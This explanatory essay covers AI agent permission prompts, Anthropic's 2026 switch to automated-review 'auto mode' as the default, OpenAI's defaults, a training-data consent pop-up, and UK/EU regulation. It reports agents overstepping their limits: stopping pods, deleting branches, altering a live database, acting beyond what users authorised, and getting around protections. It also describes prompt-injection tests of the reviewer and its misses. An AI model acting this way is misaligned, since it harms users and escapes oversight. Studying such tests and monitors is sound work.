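Vendors can measure how users respond to prompts. Anthropic tracks how often users approve commands and reject plans, and what rules they write. In June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had a rule that allowed every command, and the share with at least one rule for commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A company with data this detailed could compare two versions of a prompt within days. It is not publicly known whether any vendor has chosen a version because it got more approvals.

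Contracts can shift much of the cost of a mistake to the user. OpenAI's 2025 terms for consumers outside most of Europe capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap would be $240, which would cover little of the loss if an agent deleted a small business's database. Courts may not enforce every such cap. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, told the OECD in *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026) that limits on liability can be unfair contract terms.

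The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are legally responsible if an agent they use to deal with customers does something illegal. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, this applies even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A shop whose refund agent misleads customers would therefore have to answer to the CMA, although it could try to recover its losses from the supplier. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) argues that important gaps in liability remain, especially for the companies that develop the models.

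Some of the people at risk never see the prompt. If the traveller lets an agent read her mailbox and the agent leaks what it finds, everyone who has written to her may be affected.

### Three ways to act on the incentive

A vendor that wanted its agent to have more access could steer users' answers to each prompt, make each grant broader or longer-lasting, or stop asking by default. Each strategy would leave different evidence.

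| Strategy | What it predicts | What is documented |
|---|---|---|
| Steering each prompt | Approval is preselected or more prominent, refusing takes more effort, and the vendor keeps the version that gets the most approvals | Claude Code's command prompt has three ways to approve and one to refuse, and refusing without a comment stops the work. No published evidence shows that this raises the grant rate or that Anthropic chose it for that reason |
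| Widening or prolonging each grant | Prompts offer standing grants, permissions build up, and withdrawing them takes more effort than giving them | Standing grants are common. In June 2026, Claude Cowork had no menu for withdrawing access to a folder |
| Removing prompts by default | New sessions start in a mode that rarely asks, and the vendor invites other users to switch to it | Anthropic announced both for Claude Code in August 2026 |

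Steering users toward approval at each prompt is the strategy most like a cookie banner, but it would gain Claude Code very little. Users already approve 97% of its permission prompts, so even perfect steering could add only 3 approvals per 100. Waiting for answers is a bigger problem. An agent that stops 40 times a day and waits two minutes each time loses 80 minutes. Raising the approval rate to 100% would prevent about one refusal a day and save none of that time, while a standing grant or automated review could save most of it.

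Equal buttons on an approval prompt are therefore weak evidence that a vendor has no interest in getting more access. The scope of each grant and the starting permission mode are more informative. But the 97% figure comes from a coding tool. People may refuse an agent's first request to open their mailbox much more often, so steering them could make a larger difference there.

### Anthropic's switch to automated review

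On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had never chosen a permission mode would see a notice, and their new sessions would start in auto mode. Users who had chosen another mode might get a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. Nothing would change for teams whose administrator had already fixed the mode.

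Automated review uses extra tokens because a second model checks many of the agent's actions. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for these tokens on the day of the announcement. Enterprise customers, API customers and customers using Claude through other companies' cloud platforms could still choose whether to turn auto mode on. Anthropic said this would give administrators time to review the change, and that it planned to make auto mode the default for these customers too the following month.

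On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

Anthropic's main justification was safety. Its paid testers had approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, while automated review blocked most of them. Anthropic also hired the AI safety company Apollo Research to insert artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, and Apollo then retested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

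Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result is little evidence of how well automated review works, though, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

Anthropic also reported that, among Team and Enterprise customers who had adopted auto mode, users of the feature submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Anthropic didn't assign people to auto mode at random, so those users may already have been more productive or had more work that suited an agent. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software. But by publishing the figure, Anthropic showed that it saw higher output as a reason for the change.

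### The safety reading and the commercial reading

Under the safety interpretation, Anthropic replaced approval prompts that had largely stopped working as a check. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all prompts, so automated review added a check for users who moved from that mode to auto mode. Waiving the charge removed a reason to avoid auto mode.

Anthropic also makes auto mode the default for its own staff, whose work could involve expensive mistakes. In one session, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

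On the commercial reading, Anthropic did what a company would do to get as many people as possible to use the new mode. It moved everyone who had never opened the settings to auto mode by default. It showed a one-time prompt to people who had chosen something else, but described no matching prompt inviting auto mode users to try manual approval. It also waived the charge, so switching was free. It gave enterprise administrators time to review the change and individual subscribers a week's notice.

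Both readings fit nearly all these facts. An ordinary software company that believed its new setting was safer would also make it the default, make it free and go slowly with large customers.

Anthropic's earlier description of auto mode is harder to reconcile with the safety reading. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the reviewer had let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, and said the mode was meant for people who would otherwise skip the prompts and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. A few months later, auto mode became the default, including for people who check every action carefully.

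The tester study gives Anthropic a reason for the change, because it suggests that careful users are rare. The reviewer may also have improved in the meantime. But even if the change helps users on average, it can leave the careful minority worse off until they switch back. They can do that with a keyboard shortcut for one session or in the settings for all sessions. The announcement came a week before the change, so it doesn't say how many switched back, and the October update doesn't either.

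Most of the misses Anthropic examined in the earlier test were mistakes about consent. The reviewer usually recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Automated review therefore reduces the number of questions, but it also replaces the user's explicit answer with a model's guess about what their earlier instructions allow.

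The October extension has weaker published support than the August change. Anthropic says the data in its announcement apply specifically to Claude Code. Programmers can often undo a bad edit because their tools keep earlier versions, and Anthropic gave this as a reason for letting Claude edit project files without review. A sent email is much harder to take back. Anthropic says it used what it learned from testing Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in all its products. That is plausible, but the tests don't measure how well the reviewer judges emails or bookings.

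Other details count against the idea that Anthropic simply wanted as much agent activity as possible. The mode that skips nearly all prompts would have given the agent more freedom without the expense of a reviewer. In auto mode, Claude Code also returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. But a company that cared only about profit might have added the same protections to avoid disasters.

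The switch therefore shows that Anthropic, a major vendor, removed most prompts by default and expected users to get more done. It doesn't show that the company accepted more risk to users in exchange for more usage. That commercial explanation would be much more convincing if Anthropic kept automated review as the default in a product where it turned out to be less safe than asking the user.

### OpenAI's default

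OpenAI's default was more cautious: automated review was off in Codex when Michael and Roesner tested it in May and June 2026. Claude also asked the user by default then, so the two defaults diverged only when Anthropic changed its own. Competition could make them converge again if customers prefer an agent that interrupts them less.

The Trajectory Labs test suggests that OpenAI could have made a safety argument for automated review too. With full access and no reviewer, 19.03% of the attacks on Codex succeeded, and 5.83% succeeded with automated review. But this comparison doesn't show whether automated review is safer than asking the user, which was the default in Codex. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

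OpenAI's own products differ even more. ChatGPT's chat mode prompted users about every action covered by a permission, while its agent mode never did. If revenue from agent activity determined the design, OpenAI would have had a reason to remove prompts from both modes. Separate teams, technical limits or the age of each feature may explain the difference better than a company-wide incentive.

### Anthropic's 2025 prompt about training data

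Anthropic also designed a consent prompt in which its own interest was much clearer. In August 2025, it began asking people on its consumer plans whether it could use their chats and coding sessions to train its models. Press reports described a pop-up about updated terms with a large "Accept" button and, below it, a smaller toggle for training that was on by default. Anyone who pressed "Accept" without changing the toggle agreed to the training as well as the terms.

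This design combines a default with prominence. Given the effect of pre-ticked boxes on cookie banners, more people probably allowed training than if the toggle had started in the off position, but the effect could be quite different in size. Accepting cookies on a shop's website is a smaller decision than letting a company train on private conversations, and users had reason to read a notice about a product they used every day.

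The pop-up is a clear example of a design that favours "yes", because Anthropic could just as easily have left the toggle off or given users two equal buttons. Anthropic did present the choice on the first screen, though, and let users turn training off before they accepted, when it could have changed the terms and left them to find the setting themselves.

If users left the toggle on, Anthropic could keep their data for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who refused. Business and API customers were exempt from the change. They also had more time to prepare for automated review a year later, which suggests that Anthropic is more careful about changing defaults for customers who have contracts and lawyers.

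The training prompt also has a small connection to the case for automated review. When Anthropic compared harmful actions in real Claude Code sessions, it used only accounts that had "opted in to data use for training and analysis". Someone who pressed "Accept" and left the toggle on would presumably count as having opted in. Consent to data use therefore gives the company evidence for product decisions as well as training data.

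But the 2025 pop-up concerned what Anthropic could do with data, not what Claude could do for the user, and Anthropic gains from training data even if the user gets nothing in return. The pop-up shows that an AI company that presents itself as cautious can choose a design that favours "yes", though it is weak evidence that the same company steers users when they approve an agent's actions.

### What discourages vendors from seeking more access

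Agents can do damage that users notice immediately. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, its user will know whom to blame, whereas someone who accepts advertising cookies will probably never find out what happened to their data. Vendors that use their own agents also suffer some of the damage. In incidents that Anthropic logged internally, one agent deleted branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another tried to change a live database.

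This pressure works less well when the harm is hard to see. If an agent reads more of a mailbox than it needs, the user may never know. Vendors who follow these incentives will therefore be strict about deletion and payments but more relaxed about reading. Claude Code's auto mode partly fits this prediction, because its reviewer checks destructive commands but not searches and other actions that can't change anything. Reading a file also usually does less harm than deleting it, which is a good innocent reason for the difference.

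Enterprise buyers can demand stricter controls, and their administrators can lock the permission mode for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off. But not all of these customers want more prompts. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers toward skipping permission checks altogether. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Vendors selling to enterprises therefore have reasons both to limit what an agent can do and to interrupt people less.

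Reputation has a similar effect. Vendors compete on how safe their agents are and how much the agents get done, and an embarrassing incident can cost them sales. But customers can notice within an hour that an agent is faster, and it may take them months to notice that it is safer.

The CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking consumer law, according to HSF Kramer. For a vendor with billions in revenue, even a small chance of such a fine could outweigh the gain from a few more granted permissions.

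### What UK regulators have said about agents

UK regulators have written more about agents in general than about approval prompts. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026) warned that an agent might not be a "faithful servant". The CMA was particularly concerned about agents that aim for engagement, sales or other commercial goals, because personalisation could make dark patterns more effective and harder for consumers to see. Its main example of harm is an agent that steers people toward products that are more profitable but suit them less. A prompt that steers someone into giving the agent more access is a related but different problem.

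The CMA also describes a hypothetical agent that manages a consumer's shopping and finances. Its suggested safeguards include mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions and clear accountability if the agent exceeds the customer's instructions. The CMA doesn't specify how the confirmation should look.

In its May note to the OECD, the CMA was more specific about design in digital markets generally. It described how companies can use defaults, prompts and friction to steer consumers toward outcomes that suit the company. It also said that it studies consent flows and, where available, companies' A/B test results. Such results from agent vendors could give the CMA the evidence of intent that outside auditors lacked.

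In April, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) said that agents were blurring liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). The forum brings together the UK's four main digital regulators, which are the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator, the ICO.

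On 30 October, the four regulators published a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how they plan to work together. It created no new rules. In November, the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what it expects from companies that bring these agents to market, and complained that companies' contact with regulators "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

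The ICO has focused on responsibility for data. In a January report, it said that organisations remain responsible for how their agents process personal data and can control what an agent may do and which information it can reach, according to JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report set out early thinking and was explicitly not guidance.

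*ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October the ICO had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests and uses of agents, including cases in which agents reportedly got around protections. Its director of technology regulation said that autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence on agents. By then, ten developers, including Anthropic, had changed how they handled personal data or promised to, for example by giving people clearer information about its use.

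### Whether consent and design law reaches an approval prompt

An approval prompt doesn't automatically count as consent under data protection law. The GDPR's conditions for valid consent apply when a company relies on consent as its legal basis for using personal data. A vendor could instead argue that it needs to read the traveller's mail to provide the service she asked for. The "Allow" button would then be a product control, and the rule that consent must be as easy to withdraw as to give would not apply to it.

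Other parts of the GDPR would still apply, including the requirement that companies process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each purpose. This requirement could be more useful for agents than the consent rules because it covers the permission mode an agent starts in, even if no prompt appears. The ePrivacy Directive might also apply when an agent reads files on someone's computer, and an agent that read files unrelated to the user's request might need separate consent. This is an inference from the Directive's wording, not a settled interpretation.

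Consumer law applies more directly to the design itself. In the UK, businesses must not mislead, manipulate or put undue pressure on consumers, and the CMA says this applies to interface design as well as to what a business tells people. But the rules on unfair commercial practices are tied to "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy something. Approving an agent's purchase would clearly qualify, but whether letting it read a folder would is less clear. A programmer who uses Claude Code for her employer is also not normally acting as a consumer, so these rules may not protect many of the people whose approval prompts researchers have studied most closely.

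The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban manipulative design more broadly. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that it also addresses AI agents that act on people's behalf. She welcomes parts of the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users. Sibony and colleagues point out that the Act would let the Commission adopt more detailed rules later, known as delegated acts. The Commission might be able to use these to clarify what counts as manipulation in an agent's prompts.

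Rules about misleading prompts don't work well for a vendor that stops showing prompts. A regulator would have to challenge the default or require the user's confirmation for certain actions, as the CMA suggests for high-risk ones. It would then have to decide whether automated review is enough, since the customer has not confirmed a payment that a model lets through. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems, but it leaves them to decide when to do so.
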